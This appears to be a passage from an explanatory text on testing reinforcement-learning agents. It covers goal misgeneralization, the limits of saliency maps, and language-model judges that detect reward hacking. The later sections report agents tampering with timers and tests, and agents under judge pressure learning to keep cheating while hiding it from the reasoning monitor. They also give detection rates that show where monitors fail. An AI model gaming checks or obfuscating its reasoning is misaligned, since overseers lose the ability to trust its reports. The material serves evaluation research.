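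The *critic*, the part of the agent's network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values when the agent was at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Someone who read only the critic's output would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

### Separating explanations during training

Making the same change during training can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to pursue the coin when just 2 percent of training levels had it in a random place. In those levels, running to the end did not earn the reward.

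A little variety in training isn't always enough. In another game, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese in varying places within a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on its usual location unless that region was quite large.

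Two further experiments show that the separating condition need not involve location:

- An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time in 102 trials, so it had learned to follow color more than shape.
- An agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

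In training, a video of the key-collecting agent would have looked like sensible preparation for opening chests.

Langosco and colleagues also compared likelihoods to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. They scripted paths across a 20-by-20 grid and calculated how well each path fitted a walker heading for some particular square and one following a fixed rule about what was directly in front of it. The calculated probability of goal-directed movement was 99.99 percent for paths that led to the goal's old position and about 7 percent for paths that mostly wandered at random after a change of starting point. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

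### How a saliency map changed the reading of a Pong shot

When researchers cannot easily think of a rival explanation, a saliency map may suggest one. Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat its opponent in more than 95 percent of games, and they first thought its winning shot worked by luring the opponent. After seeing the maps, they came to believe the agent was repeating a fixed series of moves.

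To make one of these maps, a program blurs a small area of the latest frame and runs the network again. If $I_t$ is the frame, $A$ is a blurred copy of it, and $M$ is a mask that is strongest at the chosen point $(i,j)$ and fades with distance, the altered frame is

$$I'_t = I_t \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying the images pixel by pixel. The network gives every available action a score, $\pi_u$, which it later converts into a probability. The saliency of the point is half the sum of the squared changes in those scores:

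$$S(t,i,j) = \frac{1}{2} \left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest frame altered. The program repeats this across that frame and colors the areas with high values.

As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the Pong agent's own paddle. After the agent hit its winning shot, the map centered on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain the first map by arguing that the ball and the opponent move deterministically, so the agent hardly needs to watch them from frame to frame.

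Under this formula, two regions can have the same saliency even if only one affects the agent's choice. Suppose the network scores "up" at 2.0 and "down" at 0.5. Blurring the ball changes the scores to 1.0 and 1.5, so the saliency is $\frac{1}{2}(1^2 + 1^2) = 1$ and the agent now prefers "down." Blurring the points display instead changes the original scores to 3.0 and 1.5. The saliency is again 1, so the display would be as bright as the ball on the map, but the agent's choice is unaffected because the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores.

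A dark area can also mislead, because these agents had memory and the program blurred only the latest frame. An agent could remember where the ball had been and calculate where it would go. In a preliminary experiment, Greydanus and colleagues weakened the agents' memory slightly and found that this affected the Pong agent most just before the ball reached the paddle. The agent may therefore have been using information about the ball even when the area around it was dark on the map.

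Changing the opponent's behavior would test the two explanations directly. If the opponent stopped following the ball downward, an agent that was luring it should adjust, while an agent with a fixed routine should keep playing the same moves and win less often. Greydanus and colleagues report no such test, so their second explanation is still unconfirmed, though it is better supported than their first.

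### Claims from saliency maps that failed

Researchers seldom run such tests. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, all based on saliency maps. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behavior, and only 3 came with further evidence. Some could not be tested. One stated that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

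Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, using versions of two Atari games in which they could move any object. They made saliency maps in three ways, including the blurring method.

Skilled Breakout agents often break a narrow tunnel through the bricks and send the ball through it to bounce along the top, which earns points quickly. The tunnel was bright on an agent's saliency map, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If it had, the tunnel should have stayed bright when it was moved. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and in some tests moved the ball and paddle as well. The tunnel became dimmer in some positions and brighter in others. Its brightness depended on its position, so it was not evidence that the agent recognized tunnels in general.

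In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the score display was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's character. This suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorized route. The researchers tested this by freezing the score, making it count down, resetting it at intervals or replacing it with random numbers. These changes affected play, and the agent often died earlier. But the display stayed about as bright whether the agent played well or badly, so the researchers could not tell from its brightness how the agent was using the score.

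**Watching for nearby enemies in Amidar.** Enemies near the player seemed brighter than distant ones, which suggested that the agent was watching for danger. Measurements from 1,000 frames did not support this impression. When the researchers moved enemies closer or farther away, the correlation between distance and brightness was practically zero for every enemy (between −0.06 and 0.04).

The Breakout and enemy tests measured whether the map changed as expected, not directly what the agent did. An agent might dodge nearby enemies reliably even if their brightness on the map never varied. The results therefore remove the evidence for the claims without proving them false. A full test of the tunnel claim would count how often the ball goes toward a tunnel in a new place. Atrey and colleagues also used their own agents, so their results do not refute what Greydanus and colleagues wrote about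 tunneling in theirs.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses to test. The hidden hints in Breakout show why the maps are useful, since the hints were obvious on a map but could not be seen in the agent's play. The robot hand's false grasp shows why the hypotheses still need testing, because a map of the picture could not have shown whether the hand was touching anything.

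### A procedure for testing explanations

The experiments so far suggest a procedure that works for most agents:

1. Write down the explanation and at least one rival that fits the same recordings. Atrey and colleagues recommend naming what the agent responds to, what it has learned about it, and what behavior follows. "The agent understands the game" is too vague to test.
2. Find a situation in which the explanations predict different behavior.
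3. Before running the agent, record what each explanation predicts, what to count and how many episodes to run. Otherwise it is easy to reinterpret an awkward result as a success.
4. Change the situation, run the agent, and watch some of the new episodes as well as counting the results.
5. Drop or revise whatever failed, then look for a new rival to the explanation that survived.

The change in step 4 should alter as little else as possible. Atrey and colleagues warn about *fat-hand* interventions, which accidentally change other things that matter. For example, moving the player across the screen to test the agent's reaction to one enemy also changes the player's distance from every other enemy. A useful control is a second change of similar size that should not matter under any of the explanations. If the agent fails after that change too, it may just cope badly with anything unfamiliar.

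Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, went through much of the same process with their own Pong agents. Anyone watching such an agent return the ball would assume that it follows the ball, and saliency-style maps supported this by highlighting the ball and both paddles. The researchers found the rival explanation in a different kind of agent, which they had designed to choose its moves with a readable decision tree. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

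An agent can position its paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball. The researchers measured a correlation of 99.6 percent between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. Ordinary games therefore will not reveal which of the two the agent is watching.

Delfosse and colleagues tested the two explanations by making the opponent invisible while it continued to play. An agent that followed the ball should still have played well, but both the decision-tree agents and conventional neural networks fell to the level of random play. The unfamiliar picture alone might have caused this drop. But decision-tree agents trained without any information about the opponent played well whether or not it was visible, which shows that the ball provides enough information to play the game.

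### Agents that fail when a game gets easier

A less drastic change keeps the opponent visible but freezes it while the ball is traveling toward the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* with agents trained by six methods. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. Agents trained by five of the methods averaged between 5 and 20 in the normal game, but between −18 and −13 in the changed one. Agents trained by the sixth method, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6. An explanation that is right for one agent may therefore be wrong for another that plays the same game well.

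The frozen opponent belongs to a large collection of altered Atari games, most of which Blüml and colleagues designed to be easier than the originals. An agent that does worse in an easier game probably relied on something that the change removed, whereas a drop in a harder game may be due to the difficulty. The table gives typical scores before and after four changes for three of the training methods.

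| Change to the game | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: all the cars stop, so crossing the road is trivial | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |

To check that the changes made the games easier, Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people play 15 of the games. Each person practiced one game, played it for 15 minutes, and then played the altered version for another 15 minutes. People's scores rose in 13 games and fell in the other two. IMPALA agents, which handled the changes best among the conventional networks, lost more than half their performance in 10 of the 15 games. People always played the altered version second, so practice may have raised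 their scores somewhat, but it can't explain why the agents' scores fell so much.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The scores support this, but they do not identify the shortcut or show whether the agent had the wrong goal. A Breakout agent that scores 4 points with a red ball may fail to recognize the ball, which would be incompetence rather than a wrong goal. Kangaroo is more suggestive of a wrong goal. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues report that agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, which earns more points. If the monkeys disappeared, such an agent would have nothing to do, even with a safe route to the top.

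Watching the agent play the altered game is the natural way to choose between these explanations. A kangaroo that waits at the bottom where the monkeys used to appear suggests a wrong goal, while one that tries to climb and repeatedly falls suggests incompetence. The score would be close to zero in both cases, so it would not distinguish them.

### Testing what happens inside the agent

Researchers can also change the agent instead of the game. In one CoinRun experiment, researchers found a signal inside the network that seemed to detect buzzsaws, a type of obstacle. If the agent used this signal to avoid buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent hit them more often without affecting its other skills. They removed the signal and ran the agent on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent, while failures from other causes barely changed.

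The explanation passed its first test, but a second showed that it covered only part of the mechanism. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original, unedited agent failed in 32.2 percent of levels. The edited agent failed much less often, so it must have had another way of detecting buzzsaws.

Some agents plan by predicting what will happen after each possible move, and inspectors can test those predictions directly. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues built a tool for this (*Beyond Value*, 2022) and tried it on an agent that played the strategy game Tug-of-War. Each player buys buildings that produce soldiers to attack the other player's bases. The agent won 80 to 90 percent of its games against other trained agents.

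With the tool, a user writes a rule that the agent's predictions should never break, and the software finds every violation. There are three kinds of rule:

- A rule about one predicted situation, such as that a player without the right building cannot have soldiers of that type.
- A rule about a change from one situation to the next, such as that a base can never regain health.
- A rule about symmetry, such as that swapping the top and bottom halves of the map should swap the prediction. To check it, the software creates the swapped situation and runs the agent's predictor again.

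The agent's developers applied these rules to one game it had lost. The agent had predicted 103,520 changes while planning its moves. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, the opponent's top base gained health, which the game does not allow. A recording of the game would have shown only the moves the agent chose, not these predictions.

Lam and colleagues then asked seven graduate students who had never seen the game to write their own rules. After a half-hour tutorial, the students wrote 126 rules in about 90 minutes. The researchers judged 98 to be correct and another 12 to be reasonable grounds for suspicion. The other 16 were wrong, so when the agent broke one of them, the mistake was the student's. About two-thirds of the usable rules were original rather than variations on the examples provided, and some exposed flaws that the developers had not known about. For instance, the agent sometimes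 estimated a nonzero chance of winning after its base had been destroyed.

The method works only if people can read the agent's predictions, and many agents either do not plan or plan in a form that nobody can interpret. Also, a prediction that breaks a rule is shown only to be impossible. Lam and colleagues did not establish which of the false predictions, if any, made the agent lose. To find out, a tester would have to correct a prediction, let the agent plan again, and see whether it chose a different move.

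## Using a model to watch in place of a person

Someone has to read enough rollouts to form an explanation before it can be tested. A person would need about twelve hours to read one of the million-character logs in the benchmark from *Aligning Autoresearch*. Anthropic's second search for security incidents flagged 9.2 million logs. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each log and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 770 years to review them all.

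Evaluators increasingly use a *judge model*, a language or vision-language model that reviews logs or videos in place of a person. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) made the case for this. It argued that manual monitoring had so far been the only general strategy against reward hacking, but was unlikely to scale because more people are using agents and the agents' work is becoming more complex, perhaps eventually too complex for people to follow.

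Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the logs of a more capable model during that model's training. The researchers and GPT-4o detected one widespread exploit at about the same time, but GPT-4o flagged a second one before the researchers had seen it. It also caught exploits that worked only on particular tasks.

### What the judge receives and returns

To set up a judge, an evaluator chooses the record it reads, the question it answers and the form of the answer. METR splits each log into chunks and repeats the first five messages in every chunk so that the judge always has the task description. The judge returns a score from 0 to 10 for how likely the run is to contain reward hacking, and a reason to help people interpret the score.

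Zhong and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1 and describe what each range means. A score up to 0.1 is the default for honest work, and a score of 0.8 or more requires clear evidence of cheating. In their prompt, they instruct the judge to go by what the code does, not by the agent's account of it.

The record can contain only the agent's actions, or its reasoning too. It can also include information from the testing software, such as how the grader arrived at the score.

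### From scores to alarms

An evaluator turns scores into alarms by choosing a threshold and flagging every run that scores above it. Two rates describe the result:

$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{hacking runs flagged}}{\text{all hacking runs}}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{honest runs flagged}}{\text{all honest runs}}$$

Lowering the threshold catches more hacks but also flags more honest runs. Plotting the share of hacks caught against the share of honest runs flagged, at every threshold, gives a curve. The area under it is the *AUC*, the same measure as the AUROC that Pan and colleagues used for their detectors. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hacking run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting half.

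The AUC covers every threshold, including many that would produce more alarms than anyone could check. METR estimates that its staff can handle a false positive rate of about 5 percent during an evaluation, so the share of hacks a judge catches at that rate is more useful to them than the AUC.

Choosing a threshold also requires scores that vary. METR found that its judges rarely gave a score between the two extremes, so moving the threshold from 3 to 7 would change little.

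### Conflicting measurements of accuracy

METR built MALT, a collection of 10,919 logs from 21 models, to test its judges. It includes 103 runs in which an agent hacked without being told to and 1,014 runs that people checked and found honest. The best judge, GPT-5, had an AUC of 0.96 and caught 87 percent of the hacks at a false positive rate of 5 percent.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 3,632 hacking runs on 331 computer tasks by telling agents to look for ways to pass the tests without solving the task as intended. GPT-5.4 scored these runs and 2,352 honest ones, then scored two altered versions of the hacking runs. In one version, the agents' reasoning no longer mentioned hacking. The other kept only the agents' actions and the results.

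In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) got a very different result. They gave a judge the task, the agent's log and the outcome, and asked whether the run contained reward hacking. The judge was right 36.4 percent of the time.

| Test | What the judge read | AUC | Hacks caught | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALT | Full log, with reasoning where available | 0.96 | 87% | 5% |
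| Terminal Wrench | Full log | 0.97 | 82% | 5% |
| Terminal Wrench | Log with mentions of hacking removed | 0.95 | 62% | 5% |
| Terminal Wrench | Actions and results only | 0.92 | 44% | 5% |
| BenchShield | Task, log and outcome | Not reported | 35% | 62.5% |

AUC can understate how much worse a monitor becomes in practice. In Terminal Wrench, removing the agents' commentary lowered AUC by only 0.05 but nearly halved the share of hacks caught at a practical threshold.

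In the BenchShield test, the judge flagged honest runs more often than hacking runs. Zheng and colleagues describe the sample as 40 hacking and non-hacking runs, but the error rates correspond to whole numbers of runs only if there were 40 of each kind. In that case, the judge missed 26 hacks and flagged 25 honest runs. Random guessing would do that badly only about once in a hundred tries, so something about these cases probably misled the judge.

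### Why the results differ

A weak judge is an unlikely explanation. Zheng and colleagues report using Claude Opus 5 for their model calls, a later model than the judges in the other two tests. The three tests differ more in their cases and labels.

METR found the hacks in MALT through strange scores, keyword searches and earlier judge models, and people then confirmed them. Hacks that all of these methods missed are not in the collection. Bercovich and colleagues used a judge model to classify their runs, with some manual checks. Both collections are therefore biased toward hacks that a model can recognize. When METR calculated the AUC, it also left out runs with other kinds of suspicious behavior, so the judge only had to separate hacks from ordinary work.

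The two tests also gave different results on how much the agent's reasoning helps. METR found that hiding the reasoning made little difference to the detection of reward hacking, but had few hacking runs with visible reasoning to compare. In Terminal Wrench the agents had instructions to hack, so they had little reason to conceal it. Baker and colleagues did not instruct their agent to hack, and the reasoning still helped their judge, which caught 95 percent of the cases of two test-skipping exploits with the reasoning and 60 percent without it.

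The 44 percent figure also warrants some caution. The honest runs have the same average score in all three Terminal Wrench comparisons, which suggests that they kept their commentary while the hacking runs lost theirs. The judge might have done better or worse if the honest runs had had their commentary removed too.

The annotators who labeled the runs for BenchShield had evidence that the judge lacked. A log shows what the agent attempted. The grader's source code shows whether the attempt could have affected the score, and the scoring records show whether it did. In some runs, the agent tried to exploit a weakness that the grader did not have, and the annotators could settle those cases only because the scoring records were still available. Benchmarks also differ on whether a failed attempt counts as reward hacking, so a judge can read a log correctly and still disagree with the label.

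BenchShield is a tool that collects this missing evidence from the testing software while the agent runs. In a test on 144 runs, it reached a verdict on 126, and about 96 percent of those verdicts were correct. It never certified a deliberate exploit as clean. The rise from 36 to 96 percent does not measure how much the extra records would help a judge, because these were different runs from the ones the judge got wrong, and many were replays of known exploits or of the task's own reference solution.

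The MALT and Terminal Wrench figures are reasonable estimates for familiar kinds of hacks that stand out from ordinary work. An evaluator can't assume that any of the figures hold for a new set of tasks. To measure a judge on those tasks, they can mix runs with confirmed hacks into runs that people have checked. They can also give the judge the grader's code and scoring records along with the log.

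### How many alarms are correct

Even an accurate judge raises mostly false alarms when hacking is rare. If a fraction $p$ of runs are hacks, and the judge has a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 runs, or 200, are hacks. A judge with a 5 percent false positive rate will flag 490 of the 9,800 honest runs.

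| Share of hacks caught | Hacks flagged | Honest runs flagged | Correct alarms | Hacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 88 | 490 | 15% | 112 |
| 82% | 164 | 490 | 25% | 36 |

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common hacking is. With the judge in the second row, about 10 percent of alarms would be correct at o3's hacking rate on HCAST (0.7 percent) and 88 percent at its rate on RE-Bench (about 30 percent).

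A judge whose alarms are mostly wrong can still save a lot of work. A person who reads the 578 runs flagged by the weaker judge will find 88 hacks, whereas 578 runs chosen at random would contain about 12. The alarms are useful for deciding which runs to read, but they don't prove that a run contains a hack. A run without an alarm may still contain one, since the weaker judge misses more than half of the hacks.

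The share of runs that a judge flags is also a poor estimate of how often an agent hacks. An agent that never hacked would still appear to do so in 5 percent of its runs. If evaluators know both error rates, they can correct the flagged share $a$:

$$\hat p = \frac{a - f}{t - f}$$

In the example, the weaker judge flags 5.78 percent of runs, and the formula recovers the true rate of 2 percent. The correction works only if the judge's error rates are right for the agent being judged, and they may not be, because some models' hacks are harder to detect. Given only the agent's actions, GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 0.95 on its own hacks and 0.88 on those of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

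### Exploits that a judge does not recognize

A judge can also read the decisive action and see nothing wrong with it. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the problem with the search through a project's history until Zhong and colleagues described the exploit. One case gives no error rate, but the judge could evidently understand the action.

Telling a judge what to look for does not always help. On ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the judge's prompt. GPT-4.1 then caught 44 percent of hacks instead of 36 percent at a false positive rate of 5 percent, but GPT-5.4-mini's detection rate fell from 86 to 58 percent. The researchers suggest that the examples may have drawn its attention to those patterns and away from others.

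Judges sometimes miss familiar exploits too. In one of METR's runs, an agent had to speed up some code but instead tampered with the clock that timed it. The judge, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and credited the improvement to legitimate optimization. METR thinks better prompts and more capable judges could fix many such failures.

### Judging runs in groups

Another way to help a judge is to let it compare several runs at once. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this on 517 programming logs, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5, instructed to make the hacks subtle, wrote the logs, and three software engineers checked them.

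The main measure in the study is based on the *F1 score*, which combines *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, with *recall*, another name for the true positive rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Deshpande and colleagues calculate one F1 score for spotting hacks and another for recognizing honest runs, then average the two. The paper calls this average a "Detection Rate," but it is not the share of hacks caught. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when given logs one at a time and 63 percent when given them in groups. On an even mix of hacking and honest runs, tossing a coin would score about 50 percent.

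Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most when it read logs in groups. When it read them one at a time, all of its alarms were correct, but it missed most of the hacks. Reading them in groups of ten raised its score by 34 percentage points. Judges also identified the type of hack more accurately when most logs in the group contained no hack. Like Hodoscope, group comparison therefore helps least when hacking is common.

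Some mistakes came from relying on the people and agents in the log. Judges tended to treat a run as honest if the user had accepted the result or the agent had openly admitted to a shortcut. A panel of judges would probably repeat many of these mistakes, since the three best judges agreed with one another about 91 percent of the time.

### Finding the hack within a log

When a judge flags a log with hundreds of commands, the reviewer has a lot to read. HackBench, the benchmark in *Aligning Autoresearch*, therefore tests whether judges can identify the commands that make up the hack. Each command has a number, and the judge returns the numbers of those it classifies as part of the hack.

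Claude Opus 5 did best of the eight judges, with an average F1 score of 64.9 percent. On average, 70 percent of the commands it named were correct, and it found 73 percent of the ones it should have named. GPT-5.6 Sol found nearly as many, 69 percent, but only 55 percent of the commands it named were correct. GLM-5.2 had the lowest F1 score, 32.3 percent.

Every log in HackBench contains a hack, so these scores apply only when a reviewer already knows which logs contain hacks. They don't measure how often a judge would accuse an honest agent. In 128 of the 169 logs, the hacks were inserted into honest runs by a language model. Insertion gives the researchers exact labels and a wide range of hacks, but an inserted hack may stand out in ways that a natural one does not.

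Reviewers cannot save time by giving the judge only the beginning or end of a log. In the 314 hacking runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the first attempt to hack typically came about 60 percent of the way through, after a period of legitimate work, and the first success about three-quarters of the way through.

### Vision-language models as viewers

A vision-language model accepts images as well as text, so it can judge a video. Most recent tests of this have used robots. *OSCAR* (2026) gives GPT-5 the task instruction and 32 frames spread evenly over a clip. GPT-5 returns a success-or-failure verdict, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason.

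On 100 real clips that people had labeled, half of them successes, GPT-5 recognized 90 percent of the failures but only 66 percent of the successes. Errors like these distort comparisons between robots. If a robot truly succeeds in a fraction $s$ of its attempts, the judge will report a success rate of about

$$0.66s + 0.10(1-s)$$

A robot that succeeds 20 percent of the time would appear to succeed 21 percent of the time, while one that succeeds 80 percent would appear to succeed only 55 percent. The judge would rank the two correctly but greatly understate the difference.

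*FailBench* (2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It measures *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50 percent. The best model averaged 77 percent. The models were reliable when they could recognize a failure by which object had moved. They were close to guessing when success depended on whether two things had touched, and none exceeded 60 percent on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. The robot hand that fooled people by hovering in front of an object would therefore probably have fooled these models too.

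Training a model specifically to judge robots' attempts helps mainly with familiar robots. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge on 52,598 recorded attempts. Its AUC was 0.993 on new attempts by a familiar type of robot, but 0.890 on attempts from laboratories and robots it had not seen. The same model without the special training scored slightly higher on those unfamiliar attempts, at 0.900. In *FailBench*, the five specialized judges that could be directly compared with the general models they were built from all did worse.

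The choice of frames also limits these judges. RoboJev receives ten frames of each attempt from the main camera. If an attempt lasts a minute, several seconds pass between frames, so RoboJev can miss a brief contact or a fast movement.

In these three tests, a model judges only whether a robot completed its task, so it could answer correctly and still overlook a dangerous way of completing it. None of the tests includes video games or measures whether a model can notice reward hacking, so they are weak evidence about whether it would recognize something like the lagoon loop.

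### Training an agent against its judge

A judge's accuracy can fall if its verdicts become part of the agent's reward. In a small student project, a simulated robot arm trained on a vision-language model's ratings learned to line up its gripper with the target from the camera's point of view, often without reaching it. Adding a second camera angle largely removed the problem.

Baker and colleagues observed a similar failure with text. They rewarded a programming agent for passing tests and penalized it when a judge found signs of cheating in its reasoning. After a little of this training, the agent became more capable without cheating more. After further training, it kept cheating, but its reasoning looked harmless to the judge.

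The researchers could detect this because they had a second measurement that did not depend on the judge. The agent could edit the tests, although it had been told not to. After each run, software restored the original tests and ran them again. A run counted as cheating if the agent's program had passed the edited tests but failed the original ones.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied how agents come to exploit a judge's biases. They trained a small language model on a judge's scores plus a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as praising its own answer. They tried four such features on each of two sets of tasks. In six of the eight combinations, the model learned to collect the bonus, and its total reward kept rising while its score without the bonus leveled off or fell.

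In those six cases, the exploitation began between training steps 68 and 478. A judge that works well early in training may therefore become unreliable later, and evaluators need to keep checking it against people's labels. The researchers planted these biases and gave a fixed bonus for them, so the timing can't be used to predict when exploitation of judges' existing biases would begin.

Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong pressure on an agent's reasoning during training, even if this makes the agent somewhat less capable. Using a judge's alarms only to repair the environment, as METR also suggests, puts much less pressure on the agent to hide its reasoning. It could still slowly favor exploits the judge cannot see. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility but report no evidence of it so far.
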